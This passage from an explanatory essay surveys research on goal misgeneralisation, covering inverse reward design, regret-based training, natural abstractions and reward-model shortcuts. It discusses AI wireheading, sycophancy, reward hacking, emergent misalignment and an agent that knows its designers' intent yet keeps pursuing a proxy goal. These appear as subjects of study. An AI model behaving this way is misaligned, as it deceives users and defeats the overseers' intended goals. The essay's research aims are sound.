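Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, $\tilde Z(w)$ is a normalising term and $P(w)$ is the prior. If training contains no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The designer's reward then gives no information about whether lava is good or bad, so the robot keeps its prior about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the true reward need not belong to the set from which the designer chose, so the robot can consider goals that the designer could not have written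 down.

To choose a route $\xi$, the robot samples several sets of weights from this distribution and maximises the worst score:

$$\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

In a grid world called Lavaland, the designer's training map had only grass, dirt and a target, while lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the designer's reward literally often drove through the lava. Robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when they received 50 raw measurements and no signal that identified lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward used a classifier that could recognise only the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The robots that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because the behaviour they tried to explain now depended on the classifier's labels,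 which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

One version of Lavaland closely resembles concept extrapolation. Two sensors always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other the target. The designer's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have fitted the training map equally well. The cautious robot went to the place that both sensors identified as the target.

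Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran into the zero-point problem. Suppose action A scores 10 or 4, depending on which weights are right, and action B scores 3 or 5. A robot that maximizes its worst-case score picks A, because 4 is higher than 3. Measuring scores relative to B means subtracting 3 under the first weights and 5 under the second. A then scores 7 or −1 and B scores 0 either way, so the robot picks B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from training worked best in their maps, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

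*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. Low variance alone is not enough, since a plan that is equally terrible under every candidate has no variance. In the happy-humans case, minimising variance alone would give humans 90.9 units only because the two scores are equal there.

Inverse reward design can be used to detect that the designer's reward does not cover lava without examples from the new environment, but it requires features and a prior that can express the true reward. ACE uses data from the new environment to produce a few specific alternative reward functions. Worst-case planning with a broad prior also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected follow-up questions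 to the designer to be important.

### Regret over levels instead of rewards

More recently, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used regret to prevent goal misgeneralisation during training. It starts with a set of training levels, a few of which distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If the best possible reward in a level is 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop while the agent still follows the proxy.

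Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore add an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary selects those levels more often. In theory, an agent trained almost perfectly against an ideal adversary performs almost perfectly on any mixture of the available levels.

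The tests used three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In mazes where the cheese usually lay in the corner, every version of the adversary succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished them. The strongest version edited existing levels and used the exact value of the best achievable reward. It worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when it used an estimate of that reward in mazes with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

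Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret differently from the happy-humans example. They have one correct reward function and look for the worst level. An agent that can see which level it is in can behave perfectly in all of them, so its regret can fall to zero. In the happy-humans example, the system has two candidate reward functions and a single budget of 100 units, so no plan can get its largest regret below 9.1.

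Their method also assumes that the true reward is available in the levels that distinguish the goals, whereas concept extrapolation is for cases where it is unavailable. A training simulator could produce a level with the coin in the middle, but someone would have to choose the goal before the simulator could assign rewards there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels.

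### A reward and its sign-flipped twin

Every method of acting without choosing among the candidates requires a plan that does tolerably well under all of them. Such a plan may not exist, as Filan's Bitcoin example shows. In it, someone might want a high bank balance only until the blockchain reaches a certain length. Once the blockchain is that long, one candidate is the exact negative of the other. A plan that scores $v$ under the first candidate, where $v$ can be anywhere from $-M$ to $M$, scores $-v$ under the second, so no plan can score above zero under both.

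The unweighted average is then zero for every plan, so a full account and an empty one score the same. Maximising the lower score or minimising the largest regret leads to $v = 0$. The sum of logarithms is undefined, because one of the two scores is always zero or negative. At $v = 0$, the regret is $M$ under either candidate, which is half the worst possible regret of $2M$. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same bound. If every reward function is possible, an agent's regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum, whatever the agent does.

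Armstrong answered that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method". It suits goals that compete only for resources. For example, a goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing because the world can contain more of both, but a goal that values extreme suffering does not.

His main reply to Filan was that systems should discount reversals that have no evidence behind them. If someone really meant to stop wanting money at a certain point, there should be some sign of it, such as a plan to cash out or a remark that wealth is evil. Otherwise, he would treat the reversal like "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", but people expect emeralds to stay green.

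He also suggested that groundless changes cancel out. Waving a mug might cause a tsunami in three years or prevent one, and people ignore both possibilities because neither is more likely. Similarly, for each candidate that suddenly reverses a value, another suddenly gives it much more weight. Filan asked why the candidates would not then cancel to zero, leaving the system indifferent to everything.

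Whether a value survives averaging over the candidate reward functions depends on where the changes are centred. A value that continues unchanged can be scored as 1, one that vanishes as 0, one that doubles as 2 and one that reverses as −1. Vanishing and doubling average to 1, so the value survives, whereas continuing and reversing average to 0, so it disappears. Armstrong centres the changes on 1 because he expects values to continue unless something relevant happens. That expectation is sensible, but it is a prior, and the argument that the changes cancel out depends on it.

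How strong the prior has to be depends on the method of combination. If the reversal has probability $p$, the weighted average score is

$$(1-p)\,v + p\,(-v) = (1-2p)\,v$$

Averaging ranks plans in the same order as $v$ for any $p$ below 50%, so even a weak prior against reversal is enough. With weighted logarithms, measured from the worst outcome, the best plan has $v = (1-2p)M$, or 80% of the maximum when $p$ is 10%. A system that maximises the lower score still settles on $v = 0$ when the reversal has a probability of one in a million, so someone has to remove the absurd candidates first. Averaging therefore works best against sign flips, even though it left humans with nothing in the other example, and maximising the lower score, which gave humans the most there, works worst.

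Simplicity can supply some of this prior. In the tea example, a reversed reward was as simple as the original, but a reward that reverses at a particular blockchain length also needs a description of that length. If this takes 20 extra bits, a standard simplicity prior makes the reward that reverses there about a million times less probable. Armstrong did not want to rely heavily on complexity, and one good reason not to is that ordinary preferences can also reverse at a particular point. A host may want guests to stay until midnight and then leave, which nobody finds strange because people need sleep. A system has to know something about people to recognize that midnight is a sensible point for a preference to reverse and a blockchain length is not.

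Filan asked how a programmer would write this into code. Armstrong proposed penalising each candidate for complexity, random reversals and conflict with meta-preferences, then choosing the one with the lowest total penalty. He expected some knowledge of human values to enter through the programmers' choices. For example, someone writing a clickbait filter may penalise articles that are lists. That rule depends on a judgement about what is good for readers, even though it looks purely technical. A rule against random reversals would similarly depend on a judgement about which changes matter to people.

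Armstrong's reply therefore needs a prior of the kind that concept extrapolation was supposed to make less important. The prior can be fairly modest, since it only has to make continuation more probable than groundless reversal, without naming the intended goal or listing every hypothesis in advance. Such a prior helps much less in choosing between happy humans and videos of them, because neither candidate reverses anything. Under the weighted sum of logarithms, the share of resources that humans receive is exactly the prior probability of human happiness.

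## Whether the intended goal will be among the candidates

If an algorithm never produces human happiness as a candidate, a weighted combination of the candidates gives it no weight. Asking a person to choose between two images does not help either if both are wrong. Benoit and colleagues make the same point about DivDis and D-BAT, where choosing among the hypotheses cannot recover the intended one if training failed to find it.

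Armstrong considers finding the right candidate a bigger part of the problem than choosing it. He told Filan that if a system is already unsure whether its goal is happy humans or videos of happy humans, "most of the battle is already won". This can only be true when the list of candidates is short. A list of all 16,384 classifiers that fit the half-digit images is certain to contain the intended one, but the system would still have to pick it out from the rest. The algorithm therefore has to produce a few candidates that include the intended goal, without using labels from the new environment.

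### The symbol-grounding argument

Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol, or a pattern in some data, comes to refer to something in the world. For the system trained on videos of happy people, the question is whether its rewards refer to the people or just to the pixels.

Armstrong gave Filan an argument for optimism. A goal defined on the recordings always fits the rewards best, but a system with a good model of the world will also represent the people who were filmed, since they explain why the videos look as they do. "The people are happy" is then not a complicated hypothesis. It fits the rewards a little less well than a goal defined on the recordings, but far better than one defined on stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

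Suppose there are 1,000 videos, half of them labelled "happy", and the person is only acting in 20 of them. A rule based on the recording matches every label. A rule based on the person's real mood matches 980, and listing the exceptions takes about 140 bits. A rule based on whether a stock price rose that day matches about 500, and listing its exceptions takes about 1,000 bits, as many as listing the labels themselves.

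Real happiness therefore ranks far above the irrelevant rules. But Armstrong also needs it to rank soon after the recording, and many other rules could fit in the 140-bit gap between them. "The people are smiling" fits all 1,000 labels and is probably simpler than happiness. It also concerns actual people, so it can't be dismissed as a goal about videos. But a system that pursued it might make everyone smile without making anyone happier.

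Armstrong hopes that a formal definition of wireheading can exclude the goals about recordings. Wireheading means seizing control of the signal that measures a reward instead of achieving what the signal was supposed to measure. It affects a small, simple part of the world, while the real goal usually concerns a much larger part. He thinks a formula might capture this difference with little reference to human values, and he put the odds that one exists at about 40%. Such a formula would exclude the videos of happy people, but probably not the forced smiles.

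He called the whole argument his "strong belief" and said he had not proven it. If it is right, designers could define human happiness largely through examples. If it is only partly right, they would need more training data, such as videos of miserable people smiling.

### Natural abstractions in theory

The argument assumes that the system's model of the world contains something close to the human concept of a happy person. The general form of this assumption is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners in the same environment tend to arrive at similar concepts because the concepts reflect the environment's structure. ACE depends on the hypothesis too, since Daniels and colleagues use it to justify their assumption that gaps between clusters of examples mark the boundaries of human concepts.

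The clearest theoretical support comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a hidden variable in that agent's model. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

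$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

The first condition, mediation, means that once $\Lambda$ is known, one part gives no further information about the other. In the second, redundancy, $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ left after seeing one part, so either part alone must be enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of a container, and given that reading, the atoms in one half give no further information about the atoms in the other.

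Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses will determine it. Bob's latent explains the whole connection between the two parts, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since she can read it off either part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent is only safe to translate if she can recover it from each part alone. Both results still hold when the conditions have small errors.

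This is a guarantee, but natural latents do not always exist. The paper's examples are gases, coins, dice and simple random processes, which are very different from human values. For happiness to be a natural latent, a person's face alone and their hormones alone would each have to reveal it almost perfectly. Faces are not that reliable, because people often smile out of politeness.

The guarantee also depends on the data. Let $X_1$ be the part of a photograph that shows the animal and $X_2$ the part that shows the background. In the source data, either part is enough to tell whether the photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so the natural latent is that single distinction, which does not separate the animal from the background. If all four combinations are equally common in the target data, the two parts are independent and no longer share this latent. The kind of animal is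 then a natural latent only across parts of the animal, such as its head and its legs. As with the double digits, which concepts are separate depends on the environment.

### What trained networks have in common

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. One test uses captioned photographs. An image model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each photograph-caption pair, researchers find the ten nearest neighbours under each model and count how many are the same. With 1,024 pairs and unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

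The evidence has become more mixed since then. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the data are unrelated. Networks that represent each item with more numbers get higher scores by chance, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

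They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models are therefore more consistent in which things they represent as alike, though not in how far apart they place them.

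*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The paper linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then compared which links two models had in common. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with capability, but it weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

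Agreement on fine distinctions looks weaker. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the comparison set grows from 1,024 items to millions, image and language models agree less about an item's few nearest neighbours. They still agree about as well on the nearest 1% (10,000 items in a set of a million). The trend for stronger language models to agree more with image models also levels off. Coarse agreement is probably enough to separate cows from camels, but a goal may depend on distinctions as fine as the one between a happy person and a person who is pretending to be happy.

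The evidence is less encouraging for unfamiliar settings, which are what concept extrapolation is meant for. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar inputs, the models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. But when models trained mostly on materials were given very different molecules, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. By some measures, their representations were more similar on the unfamiliar inputs than on the familiar ones, so similarity alone does not show that models have found a good concept. However, these models had not trained on the unfamiliar inputs, whereas ACE does train on its target data.

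Learners can also converge on the wrong feature. Shah and colleagues trained four network designs on stacked digits and vehicles, and all four relied on the digit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this worry, the disjunction problem. If part of a network becomes active for every photograph of a cow on grass, it might represent cows, grass, or "cow or grass". Finding the same part in a second network would not show which of these it represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the models are converging to.

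Together, these points make it likely that a capable system will have some concept of humans, and rather likely that it will have one of happiness. They give much less reason to expect those concepts to match the human ones in edge cases, where an agent strongly optimizing for a goal would test them.

### Candidates that differ in the wrong way

Even if a network can represent the intended concept, an algorithm may return others, because the heads can satisfy ACE's loss by disagreeing about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this. They thought it might be a particular risk in their measurement-tampering test, where the target examples were all harder than the source examples, so the heads could disagree about hard cases in general.

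Suppose every cow in the source data stands on grass in daylight and every camel stands on sand at dusk. In the target data, animal, background and lighting vary independently. Any two of these features conflict on half of the target photographs, so with a total bound of 0.5, ACE's loss is zero for all three pairs. Given simplicity bias, I would expect one head to learn the background and the other the lighting, so neither would distinguish camels from cows.

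If ten features fitted the labels and two heads picked a pair at random, the intended feature would be in the pair 20% of the time. More heads would improve the odds if each found a new feature, but Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT did not benefit from extra models. They also found that the hypotheses these methods return fit the network's biases, so the hypotheses are not arbitrary, but they may not be what people intend. A person who looked at the disputed photographs might notice that both heads were wrong and could then collect better data.

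### How quickly the number of candidates grows

The problem gets worse as more features coincide in the source data. If $F$ features with two values each always agree there, the target data can contain $2^F - 2$ new kinds of example, one for each way in which the features can disagree. A classifier may give either label to each kind, so the number of classifiers that fit the source data is

$$2^{\,2^F - 2}$$

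| Features that coincide | Classifiers that use a single feature | New kinds of example | All classifiers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | About 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 | About $4.5 \times 10^{307}$ |

With ten features, a person could identify the right single-feature classifier with four yes-or-no answers. Identifying the right one among all the classifiers that fit would take 1,022 answers, because the person would have to label every new kind of example. So the number of answers needed depends almost entirely on how safely one can assume that the right classifier is simple, and a goal such as human happiness may well combine many features.

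Armstrong told Filan that he did not see the explosion of possible concepts as much of a problem. Adding atoms to a room also makes the number of possible arrangements explode, and physicists cope by simplifying and using statistics. He suggested that a conservative combination of many candidate values could work in a similar way.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Statistics works for a gas because almost all arrangements of its atoms produce the same pressure, so it rarely matters which arrangement is the real one. The same reasoning would apply to candidate goals if almost all of them recommended similar actions. That may be true of candidates that disagree slightly about how to weigh liberty against the absence of pain, where Armstrong thinks a vast range of trade-offs would lead to very good worlds. But nobody has shown that it is true of the candidates an algorithm would produce.

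### Conflicts that the unlabelled data do not contain

Every method that uses target data needs some examples where the concepts conflict. As the share of such examples approaches zero, DivDis and D-BAT fall to the accuracy of random guessing, as Benoit and colleagues expected. With separate bounds and 64 target examples in a batch, ACE rounds any assumed rate of conflicts below 1/64 (about 1.6%) down to zero examples and selects nothing.

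Larger batches would help with this, but the data may not contain the conflict at all. If one situation in 100,000 separates two goals, a random sample of 10,000 situations has a 90% chance of containing no such situation. The first one the system encounters could be an emergency, when there is no time to collect more examples, retrain and ask someone.

The system's own actions can also create the conflict. Armstrong described a fuller version of the faces example to Filan as a toy model of wireheading. In it, unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them appear only after the AI gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces. No number of recordings made before then could have separated the two goals. The same is true of videos of happy humans, which a system can fake only once it has become good at making videos.

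Designers could try to simulate such situations in advance. Filan objected that some are too hard to simulate in full, such as a longer Bitcoin blockchain. Armstrong replied that he had understood that situation from Filan's verbal description alone. A system that could imagine conflicts from descriptions would need far less target data. But to choose which conflicts to imagine, it would already need to represent both goals.

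### Concepts with no single correct extension

So far, "the intended goal" has meant one definite thing. Daniels and colleagues make the same assumption in their formal problem, where the concept $C$ gives a right label for every input. But for some concepts, people have never settled what the right label would be.

Physics may be a misleading example. Armstrong pointed out to Filan that physical concepts usually have one clear successor, because the old concept turns out to approximate a simple underlying law. Mass and energy survived the move from Newton to Einstein in this way. But the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

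Armstrong does not think there is a "true essence of human value" for a system to find. One of his examples is human rights, which have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where that line is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much more complicated. Another example is legal equality, which grew out of many inconsistent feelings about fairness. Armstrong suspects that people who started again from those feelings might arrive at something else.

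He also gives an example of a concept being extended successfully. The American Declaration of Independence held that "all men are created equal". Its authors did not have votes for women in mind, yet he sees a fairly direct connection between that sentence and the suffragettes. Most people now would agree that this was a good extension, but they judge it by values that the extension helped to form. Armstrong acknowledges this circularity, noting that the standard for extending a concept well is itself a value that has to be extended.

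If several ways of extending the concept of liberty are acceptable, the algorithm's list of candidates only has to include one of them, which is easier than finding a unique answer. However, nobody can then measure the algorithm's error as they would for a bird classifier, and a person asked to choose among the candidates might have no answer.

### Would a system able to do science find the rival goals itself?

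A reader of Armstrong's announcement of the CoinRun result argued that the problem may resolve itself. On this view, AI becomes extremely dangerous roughly when it can do science and engineering reliably, because it could then improve itself. Science requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and finding an experiment to distinguish them. The first time such an agent saw a coin away from the right-hand end, it would give the two goals roughly equal probability, then try each or ask a person. An agent that couldn't do this would be too limited to be very dangerous, unless it controlled weapons or had superhuman powers of persuasion.

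The part of the argument about finding candidates is strong. A system that can do research should be much better than a pair of heads on an image network at noticing that the coin is no longer at the right-hand end, and it could imagine conflicts that don't appear in its data. It could probably list human happiness, smiles and videos as separate possibilities without a special algorithm.

The experiment is the weaker part. The agent can learn which goal was intended by trying each one only if it then receives a reward, and it received none in the new CoinRun levels. Some experiments also can't be undone. The remaining option is to ask a person, which is difficult when the concepts are abstract or the answers are unreliable.

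The agent must also be motivated to find out what its designers intended and to act on it, which the reader's argument assumes. A scientist's theories are about facts, and a better theory improves predictions whatever the scientist wants. What the designers meant is also a fact. An agent whose training has made it run to the right could learn that they meant the coin, accurately predict their disappointment, and keep running to the right. It would investigate what they meant and act on the result only if it already treated its past rewards as evidence of their intentions and cared about those intentions.

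Armstrong's programme is an attempt to supply it. He told Filan that he was aiming for an agent with a process for extending its values as its environment changes, so that its goals keep pace with its understanding of the world. He presented this as a response to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's worry that capabilities may at some point generalise much more easily than goals.

In CoinRun, the researchers trained the agent further to make it pursue the reward function that a person had selected. This further training can go wrong in the same way as the original training. If every coin in the practice levels was yellow and round, the new rewards also fitted "get yellow things" and "get round things". The agent might have learned to pursue either of these, even if the right reward function was on the list and the person chose it.

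## The same ambiguity in language models and learned rewards

Language models bring the problem into products that people already use, because much of their training relies on rewards that a network has itself learned from examples. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two possible answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chosen answer $y_w$ scores higher than the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual loss for one comparison is

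$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$. With no gap, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same kind of loss to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

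If the chosen answer is always both more accurate and longer, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length can produce the same gaps and so the same loss, as can any mixture of the two. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models exploit in this way. In real data the correlation is usually imperfect, because the shorter answer is sometimes chosen.

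### Values and surface features

A person's choices can fit a moral value and a matter of taste equally well. To find out which of the two language models follow, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, first tied them together and then separated them. One of their examples concerns a user who is choosing between AI tools for legal work:

| Stage | First tool | Second tool | User's choice |
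|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Avoids harm, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, always works the same way | The first, every time |
| Test | Avoids harm, always works the same way | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user | The model has to predict it |

In the test, a model that has learned the value predicts the first tool, and one that has learned the surface feature predicts the second. The benchmark combines 11 values with 20 surface preferences, which human raters judged to be shallow, in eight settings such as healthcare and finance. Each prompt contains 5, 20 or 40 past choices, followed by one new choice.

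The nine models followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 answers, where guessing would give 50%. All nine scored below chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with the most, so more examples of the same kind did not help. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. All nine are now well behind the best models, so the 30% figure may be out of date.

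It is also unclear which answer is right, because the user's past choices don't reveal whether the value or the surface feature mattered. The score therefore measures which explanation the models prefer. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. But when they told the models to go by the deeper value, the average score rose only to 33%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning without that instruction lowered it to 25%. In a separate check, the models were good at matching options to values that the prompt named, so the hard part seems to be working out the value from a list of choices.

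People might find this hard too. In one validation study, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, and the surface features were still correlated with the values.

The prompt in the main test also allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer, so a model that had found both explanations had to pick one and could not express doubt. A test of concept extrapolation would prompt the model for both explanations and then check whether it could identify the choices on which they conflict.

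### ACE on false success signals

ACE does produce two explanations, and Daniels and colleagues tried it on their similarly structured measurement-tampering task. A language model judges whether an AI agent's work succeeded when the signals that indicate success may be false. In a trusted set of examples, the signals are always right, so "the work succeeded" and "the signals indicate success" fit the labels equally well. In the untrusted set, the signals falsely indicate success in about 10% of examples.

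ACE trained on the trusted labels and treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled, ignoring their signals. Its loss pushed two heads to disagree on a small share of the untrusted examples, with an assumed bound of 0.1 on that share. The bound was about right for this data, which probably helped.

The experiments used two datasets, each with a small language model, and averaged the results over eight runs. On one dataset, ACE came within 1% of the best method, which had an AUC of 0.985. On the other, it was clearly behind the best method's 0.961. It beat DivDis on both. ACE achieved these results without using the untrusted signals, which suggests that it could be useful when those signals reveal little, but it still needed reliable labels for the trusted set.

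### Unlabelled data with only one hypothesis

Most methods that use unlabelled data train a single model, in the hope that its pretraining will lead it to the intended concept. In weak-to-strong training, for example, a weaker teacher model learns from a small labelled set and then labels a large unlabelled one. A stronger pretrained student model learns from the teacher's labels and often becomes more accurate than the teacher.

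Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the teacher's data contain a misleading correlation. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of labelled examples that break the correlation and $\eta_u$ the share of unlabelled ones that do. Their theory predicts that if the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher given enough unlabelled data. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows, and it can disappear no matter how much unlabelled data there is.

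They tested this with five pretrained vision models on four image datasets, training only each model's final layer. When the teacher had learned from data with few or no exceptions, the student gained most from unlabelled data that also had few exceptions, and gained less as that data became more balanced.

This is surprising, because exceptions are what ACE needs. It probably happens because the teacher mislabels them. Suppose a teacher is right about 95% of ordinary photographs and 60% of exceptions. If exceptions make up 5% of 1,000 unlabelled photographs, the student receives about 68 wrong labels. If they make up half, it receives 225. A method that looks for disagreement can use the exceptions to find a second concept, but a student trained on the teacher's labels learns the teacher's mistakes.

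Liu and colleagues improved the result by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative gain ranged from 4.3% to 11.7%, depending on the dataset. The method required labels only for the teacher's original examples, not for the exceptions. But with a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the confident subset tended to leave out exceptions, so the method works partly by discarding the photographs that ACE would select. These experiments all used images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

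Consistency training teaches a model, without a teacher model, to give similar outputs when the wording, answer format or sampling changes. Some versions generate several answers, choose one by a score such as the model's own confidence, and use it as a label. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in particular ways, then tested seven consistency training methods on them.

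One of their tests uses a complete spurious correlation. The model was trained on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" fitted the training data equally well. The test then used wrong proposals and counted the model as sycophantic if it confirmed them.

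Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. A method that makes the model's internal activity match across different versions of a prompt increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. The same method reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. In their experiments, sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of approval and praise, while reward-hacking answers varied widely. Making a model agree with itself tends to strengthen whichever behaviour is already stable. Similarly, a classifier that relies only on the background is consistent as long as the background stays the same.

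For sycophancy, consistency training added 19.8 points on base versions of Llama 3.1, which had only general pretraining, but made almost no difference on versions already trained to follow instructions. Another test used restaurant reviews in which certain words went with certain ratings. The methods that generate labels had no systematic effect on reliance on this shortcut, and about half of 173 runs improved. The seven methods need no human labels for the consistency stage, but they also don't produce a rival hypothesis for a person to consider.

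### Finding an unwanted factor during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a specialised dataset, which may carry a tone or political slant along with the task. Some models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws have given harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a method for finding a factor that accompanies the task in this way without labels for it.

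GRASP relies on the idea that a shared tone pushes the network in the same direction on every example, while a varied task pushes it in many directions. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single direction in the change to each weight matrix, written $uv^\top$. It then discards this model, starts again from the original and removes that direction from every gradient $g$:

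$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

The expression in angle brackets measures how much of the gradient lies along $uv^\top$. Fine-tuning keeps what the original model had already learned in that direction but can't add to it.

A theorem gives conditions under which this finds the right direction. If the unwanted factor has an effect five times as strong as the task does on average, and the task is spread evenly over 16 directions, the direction found overlaps with the true one by at least 0.9, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. If the task has a stronger effect than the unwanted factor, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

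Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP in three settings:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial posts from Reddit | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |

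In the first setting, the model kept nearly all of its performance on the coding task, scoring 92.3% compared with 93.9%. In the third, the original model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so GRASP removed more than half of the drift. GRASP also raised the quality of the financial advice from 0.77 to 0.99 on a five-point scale. But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning lowered the advice score even with GRASP.

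GRASP needs examples of the task but no labels for the unwanted factor and no data from the new environment. It assumes that the strongest shared direction is the unwanted one, and the researchers chose datasets where this was plausible. With cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing in the weights would indicate that the background, rather than the animal, is the mistake. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could inspect the direction before removing it. GRASP would then propose one direction and the person would decide whether to remove it, which is closer to concept extrapolation than trusting the model.

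### Adding ties to the comparisons

If developers already suspect a surface feature, they can add examples showing that it doesn't matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a surface feature such as length. Training treats each answer in a tie as the winner half the time, so a model that consistently favours the longer one is penalised.

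Their analysis assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It also replaces the curve $\sigma$ with a straight line, which is accurate when score gaps are small. The best weights $\theta$, measured as changes from the starting model, then satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between winners and losers, $\Sigma$ is the average of the products of those differences, and $\beta$ is a constant in DPO. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind changes neither $\mu$ nor $\Sigma$, so it doesn't change the weights either.

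Suppose annotators make 100 comparisons. The winner is more accurate and longer in 60 of them, only more accurate in 20, and only longer in the other 20. If each difference counts as 1 and $2/\beta$ is set to 1, the equation gives these weights:

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
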